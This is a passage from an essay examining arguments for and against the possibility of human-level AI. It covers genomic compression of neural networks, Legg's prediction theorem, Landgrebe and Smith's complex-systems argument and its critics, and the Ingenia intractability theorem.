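A roundworm's genome is large enough to specify every connection in its nervous system. The genome holds about 200 million bits, while a table of all the possible connections among the worm's 302 neurons needs only about 90,000, at one bit each. The human genome is about ten times larger than the worm's, but a full list of connections in the human cortex would take at least 10¹⁵ bits. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) estimates that such a list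 is 100,000 to a million times too large for the genome to hold. A genome can instead encode rules for making connections. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire up a grid of any size. But such simple rules produce regular patterns, and it is less obvious that a short set of rules could produce a network with a particular skill.

The researchers tested this with a pair of artificial networks. The large one performs a task, and the small one plays the part of the genome:

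1. Every unit in the large network has a label made of binary digits, which stand for marker molecules on the surface of a neuron.
2. The small network takes the labels of two units as its input and gives the strength of the connection between them as its output. Running it on every pair fills in all the weights of the large network.
3. The researchers trained the large network briefly on its task, then trained the small one to reproduce the resulting weights. They replaced the large network's weights with these approximations and repeated the cycle many times.
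4. At the end they tested the large network with the generated weights, before it had any further training.

Guessing would give a score of 10 per cent on either of the tasks in this table:

| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Score before further training | Score of an ordinary trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
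| Recognising handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Sorting colour photographs into ten kinds | about 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

When the team shuffled the generated weights for the digit task, the score fell to 10 per cent, so the network's skill depended on how the weights were arranged. The method also worked on video games. A network with 3.3 million weights, compressed about 3,500-fold, played *BeamRider* almost perfectly from the start. Another task was to make a simulated cheetah run as fast as it could. With ordinary training, the cheetah often learned to tumble along on its head or slide on its back, but with the compressed networks it ran normally. The compressed networks also adapted faster when the researchers made gravity 50 per cent stronger.

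These results suggest that size is a poor guide to complexity. Counting the 636,010 weights would overestimate the information needed to recognise digits fairly well by a factor of more than 300. The follow-up study *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) also found that, in networks trained directly, the wiring within each module was harder to compress for the simpler of two tasks. A complicated-looking network is therefore not good evidence of a complicated task.

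The experiments are still far from the human case. The tasks were small, and the networks were compressed a few thousand times, far short of 100,000. Shuvaev and colleagues also let what a network had learned feed directly into its "genome," which does not happen in evolution. More importantly, the compressed networks started with higher scores but then learned no faster than others. A network made for digits learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than a random one. A network made for photographs did help with learning to read house numbers, and worked as well as one with 92 times as many stored values. The experiments showed that a small description can hold a skill, and sometimes features useful for related skills. The genome argument depends on a small description of a general ability to learn, which the team did not try to build.

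Other researchers have compressed networks in different ways. *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes a method that replaces the table of connections among neurons with the product of three smaller tables. The middle one contains rules for how genes interact, and the outer two link genes to neurons. With 10,000 neurons and 100 genes, the smaller tables hold about 2 million numbers instead of 100 million, and the rules make up 10,000 of those. In a version described by *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), the small network produces a range of likely values for each weight rather than a single value, which allows for chance in development.

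### One principle or many?

Even a genome that holds limited information could specify many separate mechanisms. If half of Smith's 100 million functional bits concern the brain, and each specialised mechanism takes 10,000 bits, there is room for 5,000 of them. The size of the genome therefore does not show whether intelligence comes from one general principle or from many specialised mechanisms.

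Marvin Minsky, who had been one of the most optimistic founders of AI, came to think that intelligence results from a large number of simple processes that differ greatly from one another. He developed this theory, called the "Society of Mind", in the 1970s and 1980s, and wrote that "the trick is that there is no trick". He pointed out that the brain has hundreds of regions with different structures, many of which take part in different mental activities. Nielsen adds that people in all cultures share some complex behaviours, such as music, dance and the use of verbs, which suggests that parts of the brain are innately specialised for them.

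In April 2000 a team led by the neuroscientist Mriganka Sur published evidence for the opposite view in *Nature*. The researchers redirected signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the auditory cortex, which normally handles hearing. In an ordinary visual cortex, small columns of neurons respond to lines at particular angles, and neighbouring columns form an orderly map of these angles. The rewired auditory cortex developed similar columns and a similar, though less tidy, map. The team then trained the ferrets to respond differently to lights in different places, and the animals appeared to use their auditory cortex to see, at least crudely.

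This should not have happened if each region had a fixed design for one sense. The experiment suggests that at least two regions of the cortex learn by similar rules and differ largely because they receive different signals. It also weakens one of the arguments for specialised devices. Vision may occupy the same place in everyone's brain because the nerves from the eyes lead there, not because that tissue learns in a unique way. But the untidy map may mean that the auditory cortex is less suited to vision, and the tests of the ferrets' sight were very simple. We can also infer little about language or planning from two senses in one kind of animal.

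Nielsen does not find Minsky's evidence decisive, because regions that look different may have developed from common principles, just as gravity explains the very different movements of comets and planets. Kurzweil made a related point about repetition, saying that the cerebellum, which helps control movement, contains about ten billion copies of a module made from four types of neuron. But repetition shortens the description of the wiring only if small differences between the copies do not matter, and Myers thought they did.

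The history of AI provides another kind of evidence. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argues that researchers have repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into their programs, made progress for a while, and then lost to simpler methods that used more computing power:

- In chess, Deep Blue's success dismayed researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game.
- Go followed the same course some 20 years later, when programs combined search with learning from games against themselves.
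- In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, sounds and the vocal tract in a competition in the 1970s. Neural networks later took this further.
- In computer vision, researchers first wrote programs to look for edges and simple solid shapes. Networks that learn what to look for have replaced them.

Sutton concludes that search and learning are the two methods that keep improving as computing power grows. Minsky could still be right that a mind contains thousands of different processes, because a general method could have found them without anyone having to design each one.

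Evolution built a great deal into animals, however, and a machine that begins with nothing has to make up for it. Trask argues in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson* that learning everything from scratch would mean running evolution again, which would take an enormous amount of computation. Andrej Karpathy made a similar point in reply to Sutton in a 2025 post that MarketNews reprints. He called a language model's initial training on internet text "our crappy evolution" because it gives the model a starting point that an animal would inherit. He still thought the bitter lesson was correct, but as an ideal to aim for. Learning can therefore replace much of the built-in design, but the information then has to come from data, and extracting it takes computing power.

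### Can a simple predictor be powerful?

The computer scientist Shane Legg proved a theorem that seems to favour the critics. Much of intelligence involves prediction, and Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, asked how complex a program has to be to predict well in general. Each program reads a sequence of binary digits and guesses the next one, with no limit on time, memory or data. It has learned a sequence if, after some point, it never makes another mistake.

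Legg proved that if a predictor p can learn every sequence with a description length of n bits or less, then

K(p) ≥ n − a constant

A predictor that can learn every sequence up to a certain complexity must be almost that complex itself. For any predictor, we can construct a binary sequence that defeats it by making each digit the opposite of what it predicts. If the predictor always predicts 0, the sequence is 1, 1, 1, 1 and so on. If it starts with 0 and then repeats the previous digit, the sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The program that produces such a sequence only has to run the predictor and reverse its predictions, so it is hardly longer than the predictor. Every simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence. If a predictor succeeds on all sequences of complexity up to n bits, the sequence that defeats it must be more complex than that, so the predictor must be almost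 as complex too.

This lower bound is proven, but it applies only to predictors that can learn *every* sequence up to a given complexity, which people cannot do. Legg also showed that the sequences that require a complex predictor are extremely slow to compute. A single short predictor can learn any sequence for which some program computes the nth digit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps for all but a limited number of early digits. At the hundredth digit the limit is about 10³⁰ steps, which would take a computer doing a billion billion steps a second about 40,000 years. Nothing suggests that ordinary life requires people to predict sequences this slow to compute, so the theorem does not show that human intelligence is complex.

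The short predictor is too slow to be useful, though. After reading n digits it tries every program up to n bits long, runs each for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps, and follows the first one whose output matches what it has read. For 100 digits this takes about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps. Smith refers to his own similar result, a very short program that meets a mathematical definition of intelligence but would take an immense time to do anything interesting. Intelligence can thus have a tiny description if speed doesn't matter. Legg's theorem does not address how long the description has to be for a machine that answers within seconds.

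Legg proved that once the sequences pass a certain complexity, probably around 1,000 bits, mathematicians working in any given formal system cannot prove that a particular predictor learns all of them, even when it does. He therefore expected that work on very general predictors would eventually have to rely mainly on experiment.

### Short algorithms and large weights

A simple predictor can still learn some things far more complex than itself. For example, a sequence that repeats the same million random digits forever takes at least about a million bits to describe, but a short program that looks for repetition can learn it because the digits are in the data.

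Large language models show that this can also work for abilities people value. Their learning algorithm fits in Karpathy's 200-line program, and most of their complexity comes from the training data. At Nielsen's rate of one bit per letter, a trillion words of English contain about 5 trillion bits, more than 800 times as many as the human genome.

Nielsen wrote that he did not expect anyone to find a program of at most a thousand lines that implements artificial intelligence, by which he meant at least matching human thinking. Karpathy's program does not prove him wrong, because inventing names does not test whether a program can think. The larger models that learn in the same way also need an immense amount of data in addition to the program.

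The complexity came largely from the people who wrote the text, as a critic can point out. But an educated adult also learned much of what they know from other people, and that knowledge is not in a newborn's genome.

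## Can a complex system such as the mind be reproduced on a computer?

Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue against human-level AI on the grounds that the mind belongs to a class of systems that mathematics cannot capture, however much computing power is available. Their argument does not depend on counts of synapses or base pairs. They first applied it to conversation in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), where they argued that no machine could master human dialogue in its full generality, because nobody had a mathematical model of dialogue and machine learning could not produce one. They extended the argument to intelligence as a whole in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022, second edition 2025) and restated it in October 2026, by which time language models had become fluent.

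### The argument

The book's target is artificial general intelligence (AGI). Landgrebe and Smith define this as AI that is at least as intelligent as a human being, or that copes with the problems of the human world about as adequately as people do. Slightly shortened, their argument is:

1. The only way to engineer an AGI is to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system.
2. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
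3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
5. Therefore an AGI is impossible.

The second step matters because Landgrebe and Smith hold that computers can only run mathematical models. They claim that neither AGI nor a machine with the general abilities of a crow will ever exist, and they compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine.

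The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, summarises the seven features by which the book identifies a complex system:

- its parts come and go, and new kinds of part appear;
- different kinds of part interact in different ways, and a part's role can change;
- several basic physical forces act in it together;
- averages over its possible states do not predict its actual path (it is non-ergodic);
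- energy from outside keeps it from settling into equilibrium;
- the boundary between it and its surroundings keeps shifting;
- tiny differences at the start can grow into large ones (it is chaotic).

Landgrebe and Smith count a system as complex if it has any one of these features. By that definition, the third step is false, because engineers have good models of some systems that have one of them. Three or more bodies moving under gravity can behave chaotically, but Jonathan Simon points out that NASA landed a spacecraft on an asteroid 200 million miles away and brought samples home. Landgrebe and Smith also accept that simple models approximate the solar system well. The third step is more plausible for systems with all seven features, and Simon accepts it for those.

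In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, the computer scientist Rapaport (2023) notices a different problem: Landgrebe and Smith's book comes close to defining a complex system as one whose behaviour mathematicians cannot usefully predict. On that definition, the third step is trivially true, and the fourth assumes what Landgrebe and Smith set out to prove.

### Ergodicity and a losing gamble

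The 2026 restatement relies mainly on ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one history for long enough gives the same average as looking across many histories at once. Landgrebe and Smith give the example of an idealised bottle of water at rest. Over time each molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the bottle, so you learn the same from watching one molecule for long enough as from a snapshot of them all. They say this stops being true if someone heats or shakes the bottle.

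Their example of a non-ergodic process is a gamble that they take from Ole Peters's work on economics. Suppose that a player starts with $100 and tosses a fair coin every round. Heads multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5, and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average over a large crowd of players changes each round by a factor of

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

so the crowd's average wealth grows by 5 per cent a round. But a single player who keeps going will get about as many heads as tails. One of each multiplies the player's wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, which works out per round as

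√0.9 ≈ 0.949

The typical player therefore loses about 5 per cent a round. After 100 rounds the crowd's expected average is about $13,150, but a player with 50 heads and 50 tails has 52 cents. Only about one player in seven finishes ahead, and a few extremely lucky players account for most of the average. Anyone who judged the bet by that average would badly overestimate their own prospects.

The gamble is non-ergodic, but the two lines of arithmetic above describe it completely and a short program can simulate it, so a process can be non-ergodic and still be modelled mathematically. Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this objection and say that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, which lack its recurring patterns. They may be right, but then the obstacle is the lack of recurring patterns, and they need a separate argument that minds lack them.

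### From the gamble to machine learning

Training reduces a network's average error on its training examples. That average predicts future errors well only if future cases come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of case is as likely to occur as it was in training. Landgrebe and Smith argue that this condition never holds for human intelligence, because people and their surroundings are non-ergodic and so always produce a different distribution from the one in the training data. Even a network that does very well in training and in tests is therefore not guaranteed to do well afterwards.

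They are right that there is no guarantee, but something can work without one. Non-ergodicity also does not imply that the distribution changes. For example, many people might each have a bag of two coins, one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time and one that lands heads 10 per cent of the time. Each person draws one coin at random and keeps tossing it. About half of all the tosses will be heads, but each person's long-run average will be close to either 90 or 10 per cent. The process is non-ergodic, but next year's players will face the same distribution as this year's.

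A predictor can also learn to handle it. Before the first toss it should give heads a 50 per cent chance. If the first toss is heads, the player probably has the first coin, and the chance that the next toss is heads rises to 82 per cent. After two heads it is 89 per cent.

Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, tested this kind of adaptation in transformers. They generated training sequences from simple random processes, some of them non-ergodic, and calculated how much uncertainty an ideal predictor would still have after each token. As training went on, the networks' errors converged on these calculated values. In one of their examples, the text comes from one of two unconnected sources, one about Harry Potter and the other about Willy Wonka, and a network has to infer which from the context. They argue that language models can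 learn a new task from a prompt for the same reason, and that non-ergodic training data makes this ability richer.

So non-ergodicity alone does not make machine learning fail, and networks sometimes learn to adapt because their training data are non-ergodic. But Riechers and colleagues limit their claim to sequences from the same distribution as the training data. Their result does not cover futures of a kind that the past did not contain, which is the case Landgrebe and Smith care about.

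Landgrebe and Smith make a prediction about that case. They discount today's high benchmark scores, partly because test questions may have leaked into the training data, and expect better tests to show that machines cannot cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Taken literally, this is already false. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁴ possible sequences of twenty tokens, so almost any long prompt is new, and language models answer new prompts all the time. Landgrebe and Smith presumably mean sequences of a new kind, which is a more reasonable prediction but hard to test until someone specifies how different a sequence has to be.

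### Can a neural network represent any behaviour?

One objection to their argument comes from a theorem about neural networks that Cybenko and, separately, Hornik, Stinchcombe and White proved in 1989. Take any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region, and choose any margin of error ε, however small. There is a network g with a single hidden layer such that

|f(x) − g(x)| < ε

for every x in the region. If intelligent behaviour is a function from what a person perceives to what the person does, it seems that a big enough network could match it as closely as anyone likes.

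Landgrebe and Smith accept the theorem and concede that what networks can represent "is not the bottleneck". This is a large concession, because it gives up any claim that networks are too simple in form to hold intelligent behaviour. But they think the theorem falls short of what their opponents need in three ways:

- It says that suitable weights exist, not that training on a finite amount of data will find them.
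- It covers a fixed function on a bounded region, while complex systems have open and shifting domains.
- It assumes that there is a stable function to approximate, which they doubt in the case of intelligence.

They are right about the first point, since we can learn what training finds only from experience with it. The second is a weak objection to a machine that converses by text. If a model can take in at most a million tokens, the set of its possible inputs is finite and never changes, although the world affects which of those inputs it receives.

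The third is more interesting. The right answer to "Who won yesterday's match?" changes from day to day, so a fixed function can't give it from the question alone, but it can if its input also includes the sports pages. A person who had not seen the result would need the sports pages too.

### Can a computer simulate any physical system?

In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. Ordinary computers cannot do this for quantum systems in the strict sense he intended, so he described a quantum computer. If he was right and the brain is a finite physical system, a quantum computer could in principle simulate it.

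Landgrebe and Smith reply that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, not a theorem. Even if it is true, they argue, simulating a particular brain would require its equations, the exact starting state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles, and a description of the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody has the equations or can measure the starting state. Landgrebe and Smith concede that a complex system could be computable if all this were known, and that their view is compatible with simulation in principle. They also say that language models are computable partial models of a complex system and get syntax mostly right.

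This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Deutsch's principle shows that AGI is achievable in practice. But the list of 10²⁶ particles matters only for copying a particular brain at a particular moment. Someone who wants to build an intelligent machine rather than a duplicate can ignore most of it, just as they can ignore most of the chance events in a baby's growth.

They add that even an exact simulation of a brain would follow only one of the brain's possible histories and could not forecast an open environment. The same is true of a living person. If the simulation did everything the brain does, failing to predict next month's weather would not make it less intelligent than the original. Papert accused Dreyfus of comparing machines with a superhuman human, and the same complaint applies here.

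### Must a machine copy the brain?

Landgrebe and Smith's definition of AGI allows for a performance match, since a machine qualifies if it copes about as well as people do. But the first step of their argument requires engineers to emulate the brain, which is much closer to a mechanism match. Rapaport thinks this step is a mistake. He distinguishes simulation, in which a machine gives the same outputs for the same inputs by any method, from emulation, in which it also goes through the same internal steps. Many AI researchers, he says, want only simulation. They also don't need to match any particular person, because there is no generic brain to copy. Human ability covers a range, and a machine only has to perform within it.

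Landgrebe and Smith answered that they had never asked for a perfect copy. They think nobody has any idea how to emulate human intelligence, or even a parrot's, at any level of exactness. This reply addresses the word "perfect" but not Rapaport's main point, that a machine might cope without emulating a brain at all. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the program AlphaGo plays Go better than people do, although it works quite differently from a human player. They deny that it is intelligent, because it cannot solve kinds of problems that are new to it.

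The 2026 paper offers another reason for the first step. Strokes, psychiatric illness and drugs can disrupt thinking by disturbing only part of the brain, so Landgrebe and Smith conclude that intelligent behaviour needs the whole system. This shows that people need their whole brains, but a machine with a different design might not need the same parts. Similarly, a petrol car stops when its fuel pump fails, but an electric car runs without one.

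Rapaport also defends partial models. He cites the computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith, who argued that every model must leave things out, and that someone who ignored nothing would be too overwhelmed to act. People get by with incomplete knowledge of the world, and a machine might too. Rapaport responds to the book's demand for self-driving cars with the kind of reliability a mathematical proof provides by pointing out that human drivers don't have it. He would compare self-driving cars with human drivers by their total number of serious accidents.

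### What kind of impossibility?

Landgrebe and Smith call AGI mathematically impossible and compare their claim to Turing's result on the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. His proof assumes that such a program exists and derives a contradiction, so no future discovery will produce one. Rapaport objects that their book contains no such proof. Landgrebe and Smith review existing methods and argue that each fails, which supports the claim that nobody knows how to model complex systems but not the claim that nobody ever could.

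Landgrebe and Smith consider whether new mathematics might help. They say it would take discoveries even more far-reaching than the calculus, and they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having concluded that no such advance will come. They point to turbulence, the irregular swirling of fluids, which they regard as one of the simplest complex systems. Two 1941 papers by the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov raised hopes of understanding it mathematically, but they say researchers later gave up those hopes. This is evidence that a breakthrough is not close. But as Rapaport says, our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined the calculus either, yet their descendants invented it.

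In the 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith say the models they have in mind are unobtainable in practice, but they still hold that no machine will ever achieve AGI, which is a much stronger claim. They also apply the term "complex system" to all organisms and all of inanimate nature. Rapaport had already objected that their reasoning would rule out a scientific understanding of anything physical, though scientists clearly understand many things well enough to use them.

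They reply that physics succeeds through radical simplifications, which were hard to find and cover only a tiny sample of the complex systems around us. That seems right, but it means we cannot use a general theory of complex systems to determine whether intelligence belongs to that sample. To find out, someone has to try to simplify intelligence and see how well the result works.

### How do people cope?

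People live among complex systems and manage fairly well. Jonathan Simon finds in Landgrebe and Smith's work a "coping argument" that makes this a reason to think the brain is not a computer:

1. Some complex systems have no adequate computational model, meaning one accurate enough for the purpose at hand.
2. People cope.
3. If the brain is a computer, people can cope only by having adequate models of some of these systems.
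4. Therefore the brain is not a computer.

Simon thinks the word "cope" changes meaning during the argument. If it means the mastery that adequate models would give us, people do not cope. Nobody can tell whether it will rain on their street at 3 p.m. a month from now, so people pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella. Most investors fail to beat the stock market. People do cope in the weaker sense of getting by with habits and rules of thumb, but a computer can use rules of thumb too. The brain's being complex and chaotic does not explain how it copes, because a hurricane is also complex and chaotic and does not last long. An animal has to control its own complexity to survive, and Simon thinks computation is the best available explanation of how it might do so.

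Landgrebe and Smith replied that the coping argument was not theirs, and agreed that it had a flaw. But their 2026 paper still relies on a similar argument. In it, they say that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence. They do not explain how the brain does this. If it does so without a model of those processes, a machine might not need one either, and if it uses a partial model, then partial models can be good enough. They could answer that brains, unlike computers, do not work by running models. But they would then have to show that no program could produce equally good responses by other means, and the lack of a model of the brain does not show that.

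"Without any preparation" is also too strong. Evolution and years of experience have prepared a person who handles a new situation well, even if neither included that exact situation.

### Realistic weather on no particular day

Jonathan Simon calls the other line of reasoning the "emulation argument": the brain is too complex for anyone to model adequately, so nobody can emulate it on a computer, so it is not a computer. He replies by distinguishing a type of thing from a particular instance of it. Nobody can predict exactly which houses a given hurricane will hit, but a computer can simulate a hurricane that behaves as hurricanes do. Similarly, a program might be a good example of human-level intelligence without being able to predict what any actual person will choose.

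A simple calculation shows the difference between predicting one run of a system and imitating how the system typically behaves. The calculation repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.2, this gives 0.64, then 0.9216, then about 0.289. A second run that starts from 0.2000001 stays close to the first for a while, but within about 30 steps the values no longer match, even roughly. The second run is then useless for predicting the first, but it is still an excellent imitation of how such runs behave, because from almost any starting number, a third of the values in a long run fall below 0.25.

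Landgrebe and Smith could fairly object that this rule is ergodic, so its long-run behavior never changes, while a person's does. An imitation of a mind would therefore have to change as minds do. That is harder, but it still does not require predicting the course of a particular life.

Landgrebe and Smith (2023) say in *Why machines do not understand* that machines can at best partially emulate the mind, as a forecast partially emulates the weather. But whether a partial emulation is good enough depends on its purpose. A weather model that cannot predict whether it will rain on a given day next month can still produce realistic fronts, storms and dry spells for as long as it runs. The comparison has limits, since meteorologists begin with well-tested equations for moving air and nobody has equations like that for thought. It shows only that a system can be unpredictable and still be possible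 to imitate.

Rapaport argues that an imitation can be the real thing when its product is information, in answer to the familiar objection that simulated rain makes nobody wet. A simulated calculation gives a real answer, and a computer's chess move is a real move. Jonathan Simon compares AI with the SP-1200, a drum machine that could not reproduce the fine timing of human drummers. Musicians still made music with it, and a sceptic who denied that it was music would have to show that the difference made it something else.

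Landgrebe and Smith also give a quicker argument in their book. Everything a computer runs is what they call a "logic system", which follows strict rules, so they conclude that a computer can adequately model only logic systems. Simon thinks this confuses a program with what it represents. He mentions the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off according to how many of their neighbours are on. The rule is simple, but you have to run it to find out what it will do.

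Landgrebe and Smith answered that such programs mimic only some aspects of a complex system's output, and that a machine whose output resembles a person's is still not a complex system. They said nobody can engineer a machine that looks after small children in a playground or silences a heckler with a witty reply. These are good tests because they concern what a machine can do. If a machine passed them, it would not have to be a complex system to match human performance.

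### Building without a theory

Landgrebe and Smith believe that engineers can make a device that meets given requirements only if they have a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour. Rapaport disagrees, and quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." Rapaport adds that people build steam engines without being able to analyse them completely. Engineers built steam engines for over a century before physicists worked out the theory of heat that explains them.

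Some of Landgrebe and Smith's remarks support him. In reply to other critics, they wrote that the tests a machine has to pass need not be mathematical. They gave the example of braking, because they know of no mathematical model of how tyres slow a car or an aircraft by friction. Landgrebe has also compared designing deep neural networks to alchemy, since engineers try different data and arrangements of units until something works.

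Engineers who build a network by trial and error, without understanding why it works, cannot be sure how it will behave in cases they have not tested, so Landgrebe and Smith have good reason to worry about reliability. But an unpredictable machine may still be very capable, and employers already accept the same uncertainty when they hire people.

"Mathematical model" can mean a theory that somebody has written down, such as Newton's laws, or any equation that a computer evaluates. Everything a computer runs is a mathematical model in the second sense, but the claim that nobody can write a theory of the mind is about the first. Landgrebe and Smith call the equations that training produces "implicit" mathematics, and note that they can have billions or trillions of parameters. A language model runs an equation of this kind. No mathematician devised it, and its makers did not need a theory of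 conversation to produce it.

Landgrebe and Smith anticipate this reply. They say that neither explicit theories nor the implicit models produced by training can capture a complex system as a whole, because training picks up only regular patterns. Their case against AGI therefore depends less on the mathematics of complex systems than on how much of intelligence consists of patterns a machine can learn from examples. The second edition of their book adds that practical skill, which works unconsciously, leaves no suitable data for a machine to learn from.

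## Is human-like behaviour too hard to learn from data?

In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, the computer scientist Guerzhoy (2026) sorted the best-known arguments against AI and found that a surprising number amount to the claim that a machine could in principle produce human-level language but could not learn to do so from a feasible amount of data.

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues went further and offered a mathematical proof, which they call the Ingenia theorem after a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia. They grant that thinking may be a form of computation, so a computer could in principle reproduce it. But they argue that nobody can find the right program by learning from human behaviour, because the search would take impossibly long. If they are right, critics now have a proven lower bound on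 the work of finding an intelligent program, though not on the program's size.

### When a problem is intractable

Suppose you are planning a party and the guest list must meet several conditions at once, such as "Ann comes, or Bob comes, or Carol stays away". Each person is either in or out, so every extra name doubles the number of possible guest lists. With 30 names there are about a billion lists, and a computer that checks a billion a second needs about one second to check them all. With 60 names it needs 37 years, and with 90 names it needs 39 billion years, almost three times the age of the universe.

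Computer scientists call this the satisfiability problem, or SAT. There are better methods than checking every list, but nobody knows one that stays fast for every set of conditions. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size n, such as n² or n³. For 90 names, n³ is only 729,000.

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, including SAT. Most experts believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it. This open question is known as P versus NP.

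### Dr. Ingenia's task

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine a Dr. Ingenia, who wants to use samples of human behaviour to find a program that behaves roughly as people do. They call this task AI-by-Learning and make its conditions very generous. Ingenia can keep drawing examples, each of which pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors or bias. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones not yet invented, and a program that does the job definitely exists.

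To make this exact, they write each situation s as a string of n binary digits, and each behaviour as a string of some fixed length. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of those that a person might show in situation s. Someone who picks behaviours at random will pick a human-like one with probability |Bₛ|/|B|, where the bars mean "the number of items in". Ingenia has to find a program A, at most k bits long, for which

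Pr[A(s) is in Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here Pr is the probability over situations drawn at random, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program beats guessing. The margin can be small, but it must not shrink faster than some fixed power of n, such as 1/n or 1/n². The learning method may also fail on most runs, as long as its chance of success meets the same condition.

For example, if there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 100 of them are human-like in any given situation, guessing succeeds 10 per cent of the time. If the program must beat guessing by 1/n, where n is the length of the situation's description, and that description is 1,000 digits long, a success rate of 10.1 per cent is good enough. That is far from human-like, but Van Rooij and colleagues chose this low standard because if even meeting it is intractable, achieving a real likeness must be too.

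### How the proof works

The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which has no special connection with human thought. You receive a size limit of k bits and a source of examples, each a string of n binary digits labelled 0 or 1. The task is to decide which of two cases holds, given a guarantee that one of them does. In the first, some fast program within the limit predicts every label correctly. In the second, no program within the limit does noticeably better than tossing a coin, however long it runs.

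The two cases are so different that telling them apart looks easy. But Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that it is NP-hard. Van Rooij and colleagues then show that anyone with a fast method for AI-by-Learning could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and run the learning method on the examples with the size limit k.
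2. Test the resulting program on fresh examples and count how many labels it gets right.
3. Repeat these steps many times, since the method may fail on any one run, and keep the program with the best score.
4. If that program clearly beats 50 per cent, answer "perfect". Otherwise answer "chance".

In the perfect case a good program exists, so with enough runs the method will almost certainly find one that beats guessing by a usable margin, while in the chance case no such program exists. Testing is quick, because telling a score of 51 per cent from one of 50 takes only tens of thousands of examples. The whole procedure would therefore tell the two cases apart quickly and with high probability. A fast method for AI-by-Learning would then yield a fast method for every party planner's list, which most experts think is impossible.

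So the theorem depends on the assumption that no fast method can solve NP-hard problems, even one that makes random choices and is occasionally wrong. This assumption is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP but also widely believed, and few people would reject the theorem on that ground alone.

In Hirahara's perfect case, the labels follow a parity rule, which picks out certain positions in the string and makes the label 1 if an odd number of those positions contain a 1. Hirahara points out that it is easy to find some rule that fits the examples. Each example gives an equation about which positions count, and a computer can solve the equations together, much as Papert solved his pair. The size limit makes the problem hard, because it requires deciding whether a shorter program would produce the same labels.

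A parity rule takes about n bits to write down, one for each position. So in the cases that make the problem hard, the limit k must be smaller than about n, and Dr. Ingenia's program must be shorter than the description of a single situation. Real AI systems don't have this restriction. Kimi K3's weights take up trillions of bytes, while a prompt of a million tokens takes up only a few million. Other theorems show that learning can be hard even without a tight size limit, but as Hirahara notes, they need further assumptions, such as those cryptographers make about codes.

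### Decoys

Van Rooij and colleagues argue that existing AI systems cannot have solved an intractable problem in the limited time engineers have had to train them. They conclude that these systems must differ substantially from people and fail to meet even the theorem's low standard. They call the systems "decoys", which seem human in casual use but not under careful testing. They say that however much the systems improve, they will be "off by light-years, wrong in exponentially many situations".

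They apply the same conclusion to language, reasoning and perception taken separately. They also rule out building a mind piece by piece, because engineers who could build and join the pieces in a reasonable time would have a tractable way of building the whole.

A program can be wrong in exponentially many situations and still be right nearly always. Strings of 100 binary digits can describe about 10³⁰ situations, so a program that errs once in a million still errs in about 10²⁴ of them. The claim that existing systems miss the low bar is much more surprising. Language models predict the next token of human writing far better than random guessing would. If the theorem applied to human writing, they should be able to do this only in very simple cases.

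Van Rooij and colleagues accept that the task may be solvable in trivially simple situations, but say that the computation required becomes astronomical at the complexity of real life. However, a proof of NP-hardness describes how quickly the worst cases get harder as they grow, and does not give the size at which they become unmanageable. The theorem also concerns matching human behaviour, so even if it were sound, a machine might still match human performance by acting in ways that no person would.

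They mainly dispute a narrower claim, that human-level AI is inevitable and will arrive soon. They argue that anyone who says a search is bound to succeed needs a method that provably finds the target in a realistic time. Nobody has such a method for human-level AI, so this criticism is fair with or without the theorem.

### Guerzhoy's objection

In the theorem, D stands for the source of the examples. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) argues that the meaning of D changes partway through the argument. When van Rooij and colleagues introduce AI-by-Learning, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. Their appendix also requires a method that learns "regardless of the distribution".

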